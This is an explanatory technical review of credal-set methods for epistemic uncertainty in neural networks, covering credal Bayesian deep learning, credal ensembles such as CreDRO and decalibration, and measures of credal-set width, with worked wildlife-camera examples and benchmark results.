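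Caprio and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which several posteriors have the same approximation, so the set shrinks to a single point and the uncertainty due to the choice of prior disappears. They consider this highly unlikely and suggest using another family or another measure of closeness if it happens. They also cite conditions under which the approximations converge to the truth as the data grow, but these guarantee nothing for a finite data set. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with computationally intensive reference posteriors confirm that fast approximations often differ from them substantially. This also affects the region of outputs. Every member of the approximate set gives the region a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, but the region is guaranteed to contain the right answer that often only if the true distribution belongs to the set.

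### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

The *entropy* of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The *lower entropy* and *upper entropy* of a credal set are the smallest and largest entropies among its members. Caprio and colleagues follow earlier work in using the upper entropy as total uncertainty, the lower entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them as epistemic uncertainty. This difference is zero when the set has one member.

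The two extreme members of the camera's set have entropies of 0.90 and 0.80. The lower entropy is 0.80, since a mixture of the two never has a lower entropy than both. The upper entropy is 0.95, which comes from the mixture (fox 0.45, badger 0.45, deer 0.1). Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, about 0.15. Comparing only the extreme members would give 0.10.

Caprio and colleagues compute only the entropies of the extreme members. They prove that the true epistemic uncertainty is at least the difference between the largest and smallest of these entropies, and exceeds it by at most $\log(K \times S)$. The lower bound can be well below the true value. If one member is certain of a fox and another is certain of a badger, both have zero entropy and the bound is zero, although the members completely disagree. With four members and ten classes, as in the image tests below, the two bounds differ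 by 60% of the largest possible entropy. The exact value is not hard to find, because it only requires searching over the mixing weights. According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the number of operations needed to evaluate each mixture is roughly the number of members times the number of classes.

The averaging in step 4 also means that the credal method counts only disagreement between posteriors as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that half of each posterior's probability is on weight settings that predict a fox with probability 1, and the other half is on settings that predict a badger with probability 1. Every averaged prediction is then 0.5 for each animal, so all members agree, and the credal method classifies the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric. The usual measures for a single Bayesian network compare the settings before averaging, so they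 would classify the same uncertainty as entirely epistemic.

### Tests on shifted images

The image tests use four ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). For each dataset, Caprio and colleagues trained four Bayesian networks with the same architecture and different random seeds. They treat the seeds as four priors, so $K = 4$ and $S = 1$. As Löhr and colleagues point out, the paper does not list the parameters of these priors, so it is unclear how much the priors differed. The comparison methods were a single Bayesian network and an ensemble that averages several Bayesian networks into one distribution.

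The first test added noise, blur and other corruptions to the images at five levels of severity. Each method rejected the images it was most uncertain about, and the score is the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, averaged over the five levels:

| Images | Single network | Ensemble | Credal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
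| Fashion-MNIST | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The credal method scored slightly higher than the ensemble on two collections and almost the same on the other two. Both methods use several networks, and both beat the single network by a larger margin, so most of the benefit seems to come from training more than one network. A later benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, is consistent with this. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, both credal sets and second-order distributions were among the methods that beat a single ordinary network at selective prediction (abstaining on the most uncertain cases). Hofman and colleagues concluded that, for this task, the form of representation matters less than how one builds the underlying ensemble.

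In the second test, networks trained on one collection were given images from the other three. The measure was AUROC, the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. Over the twelve pairs of collections, the credal method's epistemic uncertainty averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the single network's and 0.83 for the ensemble's, and it was the best of the three in eleven pairs. The single network's aleatoric score did better than its epistemic score. It averaged 0.89 and beat the credal method's epistemic score in five pairs, including all three with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

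The ensemble's aleatoric score had an average AUROC of 0.08, far below chance, which means it separated the two kinds of image very well but in the wrong direction. The ensemble's scores were variances, while the other two methods' scores came from entropies, so this result may reflect the choice of measure more than any weakness of ensembles.

The averages behind these rankings are harder to interpret. For networks trained on MNIST, the credal method's average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed, from 0.188 on MNIST to between 0.162 and 0.190 on the other collections, while its aleatoric uncertainty roughly tripled. Caprio and colleagues count the larger rise in aleatoric uncertainty as consistent behaviour, but unfamiliar images are the standard example of epistemic uncertainty. The definition of lower entropy may explain this result, because when even the most confident of the four networks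 is unsure, the method treats the uncertainty they share as randomness in the data.

### Simulated driving and insulin control

Two further experiments tested whether the credal method helps with decisions. Both were simulations, with no real cars or patients.

In the first experiment, the networks predicted the future positions of small racing cars on a simulated version of the Spielberg track, using 34,686 training examples. In the harder version, the training cars drove along the centre, left or right of the track, while the test cars took the optimal racing line, which has sharper curves. The networks again differed only in their seeds. With a target coverage of 95%, the ensemble's regions contained the car's next position 95.0% of the time and the credal method's regions 98.8%. With a target of 99%, the figures were 98.0% and 99.5%.

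Caprio and colleagues report that the credal region had higher coverage than the ensemble's region in every setting. However, the credal region is a union of several regions, and they note that it is broader than the ensemble's single region. A broader region contains the car more often, and the comparison did not adjust for size. At the 95% level, the ensemble had already reached its target.

The second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and injects insulin. Four Bayesian neural networks predicted glucose from its recent history and past insulin doses, and every five minutes a controller used the predicted range to choose a dose. Glucose levels below 70 or above 300 milligrams per decilitre counted as unsafe. The training data contained no meals, but the simulated patients ate during the test. In one version the networks had different seeds, and in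 the other they had different architectures, with 10, 20, 30 or 40 units in each of two hidden layers.

The results depended on the confidence level of the regions. At 90%, the credal controller left patients at unsafe glucose levels for 5.8% longer than the ensemble did when the networks differed in seed, and 6.6% longer when they differed in architecture. At 95%, the unsafe time was 5.5% and 0.9% shorter, respectively, and at 99% it was 0.6% and 0.3% shorter. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the method is preferable when users need high confidence levels. But the gains at 99% are tiny and smaller than those at 95%, so the results are weak evidence that the method controls glucose better in general.

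### Cost and reimplementation

Step 3 is the bottleneck, because every prior needs a separate posterior for every architecture. Five priors and five architectures require 25 posteriors. Variational inference usually stores a mean and a spread for each weight, so 25 such networks hold about 50 times as many parameters as one ordinary network of the same size. With 20 draws from each posterior, as in the image tests, labelling one photograph takes 500 passes through a network. Caprio and colleagues advise users who care most about efficiency to choose non-Bayesian methods. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin name "large computational overheads" as the drawback of the approach.

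Other researchers have had to guess how the method was implemented. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood (2025)* reports that no code or implementation details were public and that the method's developers did not reply to several attempts to contact them. Its version chooses the prior means at random between −1 and 1 and the standard deviations between 0.1 and 2, then takes one sample from each posterior. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration (2026)* does the same. Löhr and colleagues instead use ten priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3, and average 20 samples from each posterior.

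These versions produce different kinds of set. With one draw per posterior, each member is the prediction of a single weight setting, so members can differ by chance even if the posteriors are identical. Averaging 20 draws removes much of that chance variation, so the spread comes mainly from differences between the posteriors. A benchmark result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other, or about the original.

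### Which errors the set covers

Caprio and colleagues claim that their method is more robust than a single Bayesian network to a wrong prior or likelihood and to shifts in the data. The claim relies on a theorem about distance. They define the distance between a credal set $\mathcal{Q}$ and a true distribution $\Psi$ as the distance from $\Psi$ to the nearest member, so for every member $P$,

$$d(\mathcal{Q}, \Psi) = \inf_{P' \in \mathcal{Q}} d(P', \Psi) \le d(P, \Psi).$$

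The theorem follows directly from the definition of an infimum, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Adding any distribution to the set, however absurd, can only reduce the set's distance to the true distribution or leave it unchanged. The set of all distributions is therefore at distance zero from every possible truth, but it predicts nothing. The theorem also does not identify which member of the set is nearest to the truth. A set that contains a good model helps the user only if it is also narrow enough to be informative.

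They apply the same argument to training data that come partly from one likelihood and partly from another. Both likelihoods may belong to the set, but the method computes each posterior with a single likelihood for all the data, so no posterior represents a data set whose likelihood changes partway through.

They add that a badly chosen set of priors corrects itself to some extent, because conflict between the priors and the data widens the set of posteriors. This can happen when the priors are wrong in different ways, but if they are all wrong in the same way, their posteriors may agree closely, leaving the set narrow.

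Credal Bayesian deep learning covers an error in the prior when a mixture of the chosen priors is right or nearly right, and an error in the likelihood when one of the chosen architectures is right or nearly right. The image and driving tests used only one architecture, so the set offered no protection against an error in it. Only one version of the pancreas experiment varied the architecture, and only in the width of the layers.

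All members also share the same inputs. In the pancreas experiment, every network received past glucose and insulin but nothing about meals, so a network with 40 units per layer had no more information about meals than one with 10. An extra input, such as the camera's infrared channel, can make overlapping classes separable. However, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) points out that it also leaves more of the input space without training examples, which raises epistemic uncertainty. If every member of a credal set lacks that input, the set reflects neither the better separation nor the added epistemic uncertainty.

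The members also share the same set of possible outputs. Caprio and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a coin toss, where an analyst lists heads and tails but leaves out the coin landing on its edge, breaking on landing or disappearing down a crack in the floor. They argue that statistical inference needs assumptions, and that working in full generality would rarely lead to any conclusion. The camera's designers made a similar choice when they listed three animals, and adding priors or architectures does not change that list.

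## Ensembles of networks read as sets of distributions

A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Researchers treat the disagreement between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Each network has a single set of weights, so an ensemble avoids the approximate posteriors that make credal Bayesian deep learning computationally demanding. Researchers usually average the predictions into one distribution. Several methods published since 2024 instead keep the predictions separate and build a credal set from them. These methods differ mainly in what makes the networks' predictions vary.

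### The hull and the box

Suppose three networks look at the same photograph from the wildlife camera:

| | Fox | Badger | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

One way to build a set is to take the three distributions and all their mixtures, as credal Bayesian deep learning does. This is their *convex hull*. The other way uses only the last two rows. A *box credal set* contains every distribution whose probability for each class lies within that class's interval. With $M$ networks, where network $i$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{i,k}$, the two sets are

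$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{hull}} = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^M \pi_i p_i : \pi_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \pi_i = 1\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{Q}_{\text{box}} = \Big\{p : \min_i p_{i,k} \le p_k \le \max_i p_{i,k} \text{ for all } k,\ \sum_k p_k = 1\Big\}.$$

The distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is in the box, since each number lies within its interval and the three sum to one, but it is not in the hull. Only network B gives fox a probability as low as 0.5, so a mixture that gives fox 0.5 must put all its weight on B, and B gives badger 0.4 instead of 0.2.

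The box always contains the hull, and the two are identical when there are only two classes. In this example, the box has 1.75 times the area of the hull. Each animal has the same lower and upper probability in both sets, but the maximum entropy is 1.00 in the hull and 1.04 in the box. The minimum is 0.80 in both. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as the maximum entropy minus the minimum, is therefore 0.20 for the hull and 0.24 for the box. For an ordinary ensemble, it is instead measured as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is 0.06 here.

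Most of the methods below use the box, partly because it is faster. Adding networks slows each step of the search for the highest entropy in a hull, but not in a box. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that computing the uncertainties for one set of test images took 308 seconds with a method that uses hulls and 116 to 165 seconds with four that use boxes. The box also ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones slightly better, by 0.2 to 1.0 points of AUROC in all 20 comparisons. That is a reason to use the box for ranking, but it is not evidence that the extra distributions in the box, which match no network's prediction or mixture of predictions, are plausible.

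Adding a fourth network can widen either set but never narrow it. In the same experiments, the average uncertainty on ordinary test images was about 65% higher with 20 networks than with five, even though the images were the same and the larger ensemble had no less information about them. The width of a set is therefore mainly useful for comparison with other sets from the same ensemble. One badly trained network can also greatly widen an interval, whereas averaging would reduce its influence. Credal ensembling, a 2025 method that uses the hull, lets the user discard outlying predictions to limit this effect.

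### Random starting weights

The simplest of these methods is the credal wrapper (2025). It takes an existing deep ensemble, whose networks started from different random weights, and forms the box from their outputs. When the user needs a single prediction, the wrapper moves the same fraction $\beta$ of the way up every interval, choosing $\beta$ so that the results sum to one. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formula as

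$$p^*_k = \underline{p}_k + \beta(\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k), \qquad \beta = \frac{1 - \sum_k \underline{p}_k}{\sum_k (\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k)}.$$

In the example, the lower probabilities and the interval widths each sum to 0.7, so $\beta = 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. The single prediction is about (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), close to the plain average, (0.600, 0.233, 0.167).

The networks in such an ensemble have the same training data, labels, architecture and loss function. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* objects that their disagreement "mainly reflects sensitivity to optimization randomness rather than uncertainty from more substantive sources". It makes the same objection to credal ensembling and to the relative-likelihood method described next. It adds that credal Bayesian deep learning also relies on random initialisation to set its priors.

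The objection is partly right, because a random seed is not a hypothesis about foxes or badgers and gives no reason to believe a prediction. But when two networks fit the training photographs equally well and disagree about a new one, the training photographs don't determine how to classify it. This is approximation uncertainty in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's sense. Training networks from different random seeds can reveal examples of it, but it is unclear whether it reveals enough of them.

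*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* gives a reason to doubt credal sets built from ensembles. Before training, networks with ordinary random weights all predict roughly equal probabilities for every class. The credal set is therefore tiny when uncertainty about the right model is greatest, and it grows as the networks learn. The trained networks also tend to cluster around the best-fitting one, so the set misses other models that fit almost as well.

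### Models that fit nearly as well as the best

The relative-likelihood method keeps the models that score at least $\alpha$ on relative likelihood, the first section's measure of fit compared with the best-fitting model. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin produce six heads. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and the relative likelihood of the true chance is

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.6^6 \times 0.4^4} \approx 0.82.$$

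A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes the truth, while a threshold of 0.8 includes it at the cost of a wider set.

Nobody can list every network that passes the threshold, so the method approximates the set with an ensemble:

1. Train a reference network to fit as well as possible.
2. Choose target values of relative likelihood, evenly spaced from $\alpha$ towards 1.
3. Start each new network with a strong bias towards one class. In the camera's case, the first network would begin almost certain of a fox, the second of a badger, the third of a deer, and the fourth of a fox again.
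4. Train each network until it reaches its target, then stop.
5. Form the box from the networks' outputs.

Because of step 3, the box initially contains every distribution over the classes and shrinks during training, as a representation of ignorance about the listed classes should.

The paper's experiments used ensembles of ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. With $\alpha = 1$, the method detected images from other collections about as well as the best rival credal method on four of the five collections, and the wrapper was slightly ahead on the fifth. Lower thresholds did worse. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, AUROC fell from 0.948 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.906 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.582 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The paper's explanation is that poorly fitting models also disagree about familiar images, which makes those harder to tell from unfamiliar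 ones.

At $\alpha = 1$, every network trains until it fits about as well as the reference network, so the spread of the set comes from the different starting weights and biases. The complaint about random initialisation therefore applies most directly to this setting, which is also the best at detecting unfamiliar images. Lower thresholds produce wider sets, which contain the distribution of human labels more often.

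### Shifting the outputs of one model

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* applies the same idea of plausibility without training any further networks. It starts from one trained model and its *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For each class $k$, the method adds a constant $t$ to that class's logit on every training example and checks how much the fit suffers. The shift is acceptable as long as

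$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\log p_{y_n}(x_n; t) - \log p_{y_n}(x_n; 0)\right] \ge \log \alpha,$$

where $p_{y_n}(x_n; t)$ is the probability of the correct label after the shift. The left-hand side is a concave function of $t$, so the acceptable shifts form an interval, and a simple search finds its two ends. Applying these two shifts to a new photograph gives the lower and upper probability of class $k$.

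The budget applies to the total over all training examples, so it allows less movement as the data grow. For example, suppose a model gives fox a probability of 0.7 for every photograph, and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the training data contain 7 foxes and 3 badgers, the probability of a fox can move between 0.52 and 0.85. With 700 foxes and 300 badgers, it can move only between 0.68 and 0.72. In this respect the method behaves like the imprecise Dirichlet model.

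However, the width of the set says little about how unusual a photograph is. Adding $t$ to a class's logit multiplies the odds on that class by $e^t$, which turns a probability $p_k$ into

$$\frac{e^t p_k}{e^t p_k + 1 - p_k}.$$

The acceptable values of $t$ come from the training data and are the same for every new photograph. Suppose they allow the odds on fox to halve or double. If the model gives fox a probability of 0.5, the interval is 0.33 to 0.67. If the model gives fox 0.98, the interval is 0.96 to 0.99, whether the photograph shows a typical fox or a raccoon that the model mistakes for one. Two photographs with the same three probabilities always receive the same credal set so, as in the coin example, the set doesn't show whether a probability of 0.5 is well supported or uninformed.

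The experiments are consistent with this reading but do not settle it. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ensemble methods achieved slightly higher AUROC than decalibration, but they could require training ten or more networks. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* compared seven methods on images with human labels, and decalibration came last at selective prediction. Its underlying model was also the least accurate of the seven, which would account for some of the gap.

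The method's main advantage is that it works on models few people could retrain. The paper applies it to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data, and to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. With TabPFN, choosing the most uncertain cases to label next improved accuracy more than choosing at random did. With CLIP, the user writes the list of classes when asking for a prediction and could add "a photo of a raccoon" without retraining anything. The paper acknowledges that uncertainty should then also cover the choice of labels and wording, and leaves this as an open problem.

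### Training on the hardest examples

Two other methods try to make the members of the set differ in something more meaningful than a random seed. Both use *distributionally robust optimisation*, a way of training that prepares a model for data unlike the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which measures how badly the model fits each example. Robust training minimises the worst average that an adversary could produce by reweighting the examples:

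$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N w_n L_n(\theta), \qquad 0 \le w_n \le \frac{1}{\delta}, \quad \sum_n w_n = N.$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on example $n$, and $\delta$ limits the weight the adversary can put on any example to at most $1/\delta$. The worst choice puts this maximum weight on the hardest fraction $\delta$ of the examples and zero on the rest. If four photographs have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, their ordinary average is 0.9. With $\delta = 0.5$, the adversary keeps only the first two and doubles their weight, so the worst average is 1.5. Hard examples get more weight because they often come from groups that are rare in the training data and may be more common once the model is in use.

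In credal deep ensembles (2024), each network has two outputs per class, one for the lower probability and one for the upper. The lower output is trained on the hardest examples and the upper on all of them. Every network uses the same $\delta$, so differences between the networks still come mainly from their starting weights.

The intervals are extremely narrow. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* attributes this to the loss function, which pushes the two outputs towards each other until the network makes almost a single prediction. In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, the average interval was about 0.0009 wide, compared with 0.021 for the wrapper. Narrow intervals can still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but users could hardly treat such narrow intervals as literal ranges of plausible probabilities.

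CreDRO, the method that *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposes, leaves the network unchanged and varies $\delta$ across the ensemble. The user chooses the most pessimistic setting $\delta_G$, which must be at least 0.5 and below 1. Network $i$ of $M$ then trains with

$$\delta_i = \delta_G + \frac{i-1}{M-1}(1 - \delta_G).$$

With five networks and $\delta_G = 0.5$, the settings are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. In each batch of 128 images, the first network learns from the hardest 64, the next from the hardest 80, and so on up to the last, which trains in the ordinary way on all 128. The networks' outputs again form a box. The networks differ in how far their training allows for future data to depart from the training data, and in their random starting weights.

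### CreDRO's results

The main experiment used ensembles of 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), objects and animals from two larger collections (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The scores are AUROC in percent:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
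| Ordinary ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Credal ensembling | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| CreDRO training without sets | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| CreDRO | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

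The scores for the wrapper, credal ensembling and credal deep ensembles come from reruns by developers of competing methods, not from the original papers. CreDRO scored highest on all five collections. Its averaged prediction was also more accurate than the ordinary ensemble's on ordinary test images, at 96.4% against 95.7%.

The table suggests that robust training and the credal set improve the ensemble by roughly the same amount. Averaged over the five collections, the ordinary ensemble scores 91.4. Building a credal set by reading its outputs as a box raises the score to 92.6, robust training alone raises it to 92.5, and doing both raises it to 94.0.

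Even the best of these scores produces many false alarms. With 20 networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the ImageNet pictures also flagged 37.2% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the house-number pictures instead, it flagged 9.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

In a second test, the networks classified microscope images of lymph-node tissue as tumour or not. The training images came from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and the test images came from two other centres that used different makes. Each method rejected increasing numbers of the images it was most uncertain about. Overall, CreDRO was more accurate on the remaining images than an ordinary ensemble or credal deep ensembles. The accuracy of credal deep ensembles fell as they rejected more images, whereas it should rise if the uncertainty score is useful.

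### How far reweighting reaches

CreDRO explains these results by arguing that disagreement about possible shifts is more informative than disagreement between random seeds. If so, raising $\delta_G$, which narrows the range of assumed shifts, should weaken the method. With five networks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered AUROC by 0.5 points on house numbers and changed it by at most 0.1 points on the other four collections. At $\delta_G = 0.9$, every network learns from at least 115 of the 128 images in a batch, so the networks assume nearly the same shift. Yet CreDRO still beat the wrapper by at least a point on every collection.

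The paper interprets this stability as robustness, because an ensemble with several settings depends little on any one of them. That would explain why the exact value of $\delta_G$ is unimportant, but not why the benefit remains when all the settings are nearly the same. Training on slightly harder examples may be enough to produce better networks. A direct test would train every network with the same setting below 1 and vary only the seeds, but the paper does not report one.

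Another reason for doubt is that part of CreDRO's lead may come from a detail of training other than reweighting. In the main experiment, CreDRO's twentieth network has $\delta = 1$, so by the formula it trains in the same way as every network in the wrapper. It classified 95.6% of the test images correctly, while the wrapper's networks averaged 94.3%. Reweighting cannot explain this difference, which suggests that the two ensembles' training also differed in some other way.

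An experiment with wrong labels is stronger evidence for the method. The researchers mislabelled 20% of the training images and trained ensembles of five networks. The network with $\delta = 1$ was about as accurate as the wrapper's networks (83.8% against an average of 84.4%), so the comparison looks fairer. CreDRO detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.9, against 83.7 for the wrapper. A variant that emphasised randomly chosen images instead of the hardest ones had an AUROC of 83.8. Choosing hard examples therefore seems to help, but the variety of assumed shifts has not been shown to be the reason.

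However well CreDRO scores, its adversary can only reweight examples already in the training data, and with $\delta$ at least 0.5 it can at most double their weights. If 2% of the camera's training photographs show animals in snow, the most pessimistic network is trained as if about 4% did. If none shows a raccoon, reweighting cannot add one. The scanner experiment also falls outside the shifts that the method formally considers, because reweighting images from one make of scanner never produces an image from another. CreDRO's success there is encouraging empirically, but every test image still had one of the same two labels.

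Reweighting could even make matters worse if the training data included a few raccoons labelled "badger". The networks would probably fit these photographs badly, so the adversary would select them, and the most pessimistic networks would be trained hardest to classify raccoons as badgers. The experiment with wrong labels suggests that random errors do limited harm, but these errors would be consistent, which would make them more like the underrepresented groups that the method is designed to emphasise.

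### One network that predicts the set

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of one network on every new photograph. Wang and colleagues train a single network, the student, to reproduce the box that an ensemble would give. With $C$ classes, the student has $2C + 1$ outputs: the $C$ probabilities in the single prediction $p^*$, the $C$ interval widths, and the fraction $\beta$. For the three networks above, it would learn to output about (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), widths of (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and a $\beta$ of 0.43, from which a user can recover all three intervals.

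The researchers tested student networks that had learned from five-network ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. With VGG16, the student detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.6, against 90.0 for the ensemble. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the student scored 96.7 and the ensemble 89.5. These gaps do not show that the student had learned more than the ensemble, because the student's score came from a credal set and the ensemble's from the ordinary measure of disagreement. When the researchers used the ensemble's total uncertainty, its scores rose to 91.5 with VGG16 and 94.9 with ResNet-50. The ensemble was also more accurate than the student on ordinary images (93.5% against 92.2% with VGG16), and its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

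An unfamiliar photograph can produce a wide set in an ensemble because separately trained networks respond to it differently. The student is a single network, so it extrapolates its output for a raccoon from the set widths it learned on training images.

### Sets as training labels

In all these methods, each training photograph has one label, or one distribution over labels, and the uncertainty comes from the models. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* puts the uncertainty into the labels. Suppose seven of ten rangers label a photograph taken at dusk as a fox and three label it as a badger. An ordinary method might train on the distribution (0.7, 0.3, 0). The paper's method trains on the set of all distributions that give fox at least 0.7, leaving the remaining 0.3 unassigned.

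One network with two output layers learns from this set. The pessimistic layer trains on the member of the set it fits worst, and the optimistic layer trains on the one it fits best. If both layers currently predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the pessimistic target is (0.7, 0, 0.3), with the spare 0.3 assigned to deer, the least probable class. The optimistic target is (1, 0, 0), with the spare 0.3 assigned to fox, the most probable class. For a new photograph, the credal set consists of the two outputs and all mixtures of them, and the distance between the outputs is the uncertainty score.

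With about 50 human labels per image from CIFAR-10H, the method classified 87.0% of test images correctly, the same as an ensemble of five networks. In selective prediction, the area under its accuracy curve was 97.1%, compared with 96.9% for the ensemble and 97.2% for the best rival. Its advantage over the ensemble was larger on CIFAR-100, where the labels were another network's predictions. There, its accuracy was 77.2% against the ensemble's 72.7%, and the area under the curve was 90.6% against 86.5%. The method uses one network with a second output layer, so it also needs much less computation than an ensemble.

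The construction discards some of what the rangers reported. It allows deer a probability of 0.3 even though none of them chose deer, and it treats deer no differently from badger, which three of them chose. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the true distribution is in the label set, which would be false here if the true probability of a fox were 0.6. If the photograph showed a raccoon and the rangers split between badger and fox, the label set would reflect some doubt, but if all ten chose badger, it would contain only the distribution that gives badger a probability of 1.

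## Measuring how wide a set is and testing whether it covers the truth

The tests in the previous section ranked photographs by uncertainty, which requires turning each credal set into a single number. So far that number has mostly been the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Other measures can rank the same photographs in a different order. None of these measures can show whether the set contains the true distribution, so researchers need separate methods to test coverage.

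### Entropy difference and the widest gap

The three networks in the previous section produced a box in which fox has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, badger between 0.1 and 0.4, and deer between 0.1 and 0.3. Its entropy difference is 0.34 bits, or 0.24 in natural logarithms.

Entropy changes slowly near an even split and quickly near certainty, so the entropy difference is a distorted measure of a set's width. With two classes, the intervals from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0 to 0.1 are equally wide, but their entropy differences are 0.007 bits and 0.47 bits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out another defect. Any two-class set that includes both an even split and certainty about one class gets the maximum score of 1 bit. The intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] therefore get the same score, even though the second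 is twice as wide.

*Maximum mean imprecision* avoids entropy altogether. It is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

$$\max_{A}\ \left[\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\right].$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.2 for fox, 0.3 for badger and 0.2 for deer. Each pair of animals has the same gap as the animal it leaves out, so the largest gap is 0.3. With more classes, a group can have a wider gap than any single class. If one network predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), each class has a gap of 0.3, but the first two classes together have a gap of 0.6. The event "one of the listed classes" always has a gap of zero.

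### The generalised Hartley measure

The Hartley measure of a list of $n$ possibilities is $\log_2 n$, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. The *generalised Hartley measure* extends this to credal sets by dividing a total belief of 1 among groups of outcomes. The share of a group, its *mass*, is the part of its lower probability that its smaller subgroups do not account for:

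$$m(Q) = \sum_{A \subseteq Q} (-1)^{|Q \setminus A|}\, \underline{P}(A), \qquad \text{GH} = \sum_{Q} m(Q) \log_2 |Q|,$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of outcomes in $Q$. For the three networks, the calculation is:

| Group | Lower probability | Mass | $\log_2$ of size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Badger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fox or badger | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
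| Fox or deer | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Badger or deer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.16 |

The total is about 0.36 bits. Deer has a probability of at most 0.3, so "fox or badger" has a lower probability of 0.7. The separate lower probabilities of fox and badger sum to only 0.6. The remaining 0.1 belongs to one of the two animals, but the set does not determine which.

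The number of groups doubles with every extra class. Three classes give 8 groups, ten give 1,024, and the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 give about $10^{30}$, so the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for developing maximum mean imprecision, which has an upper bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of classes.

Both measures depend only on the lower probabilities of events. With three classes, the hull and the box have the same lower probabilities, so they score the same on both measures even though the box is larger. The entropy difference does distinguish them.

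### Why volume misleads

The most obvious measure of a set's size is its volume, meaning length for two classes, area for three and so on. In *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) checked volume against conditions that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should meet. Such a measure should change continuously as the set changes, never fall when the set grows, and fall to zero as every event's lower and upper probabilities converge. For two classes, volume satisfies these three conditions and most of the others on their list. A two-class set is an interval, and its length is proportional to both maximum mean imprecision and the generalised Hartley measure.

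With three classes, a set can have zero area even when the probability of a class varies widely within it. In the camera's set from the first section, every member gives deer a probability of 0.1, so the set is a line segment with zero area, but the probability of a fox ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.

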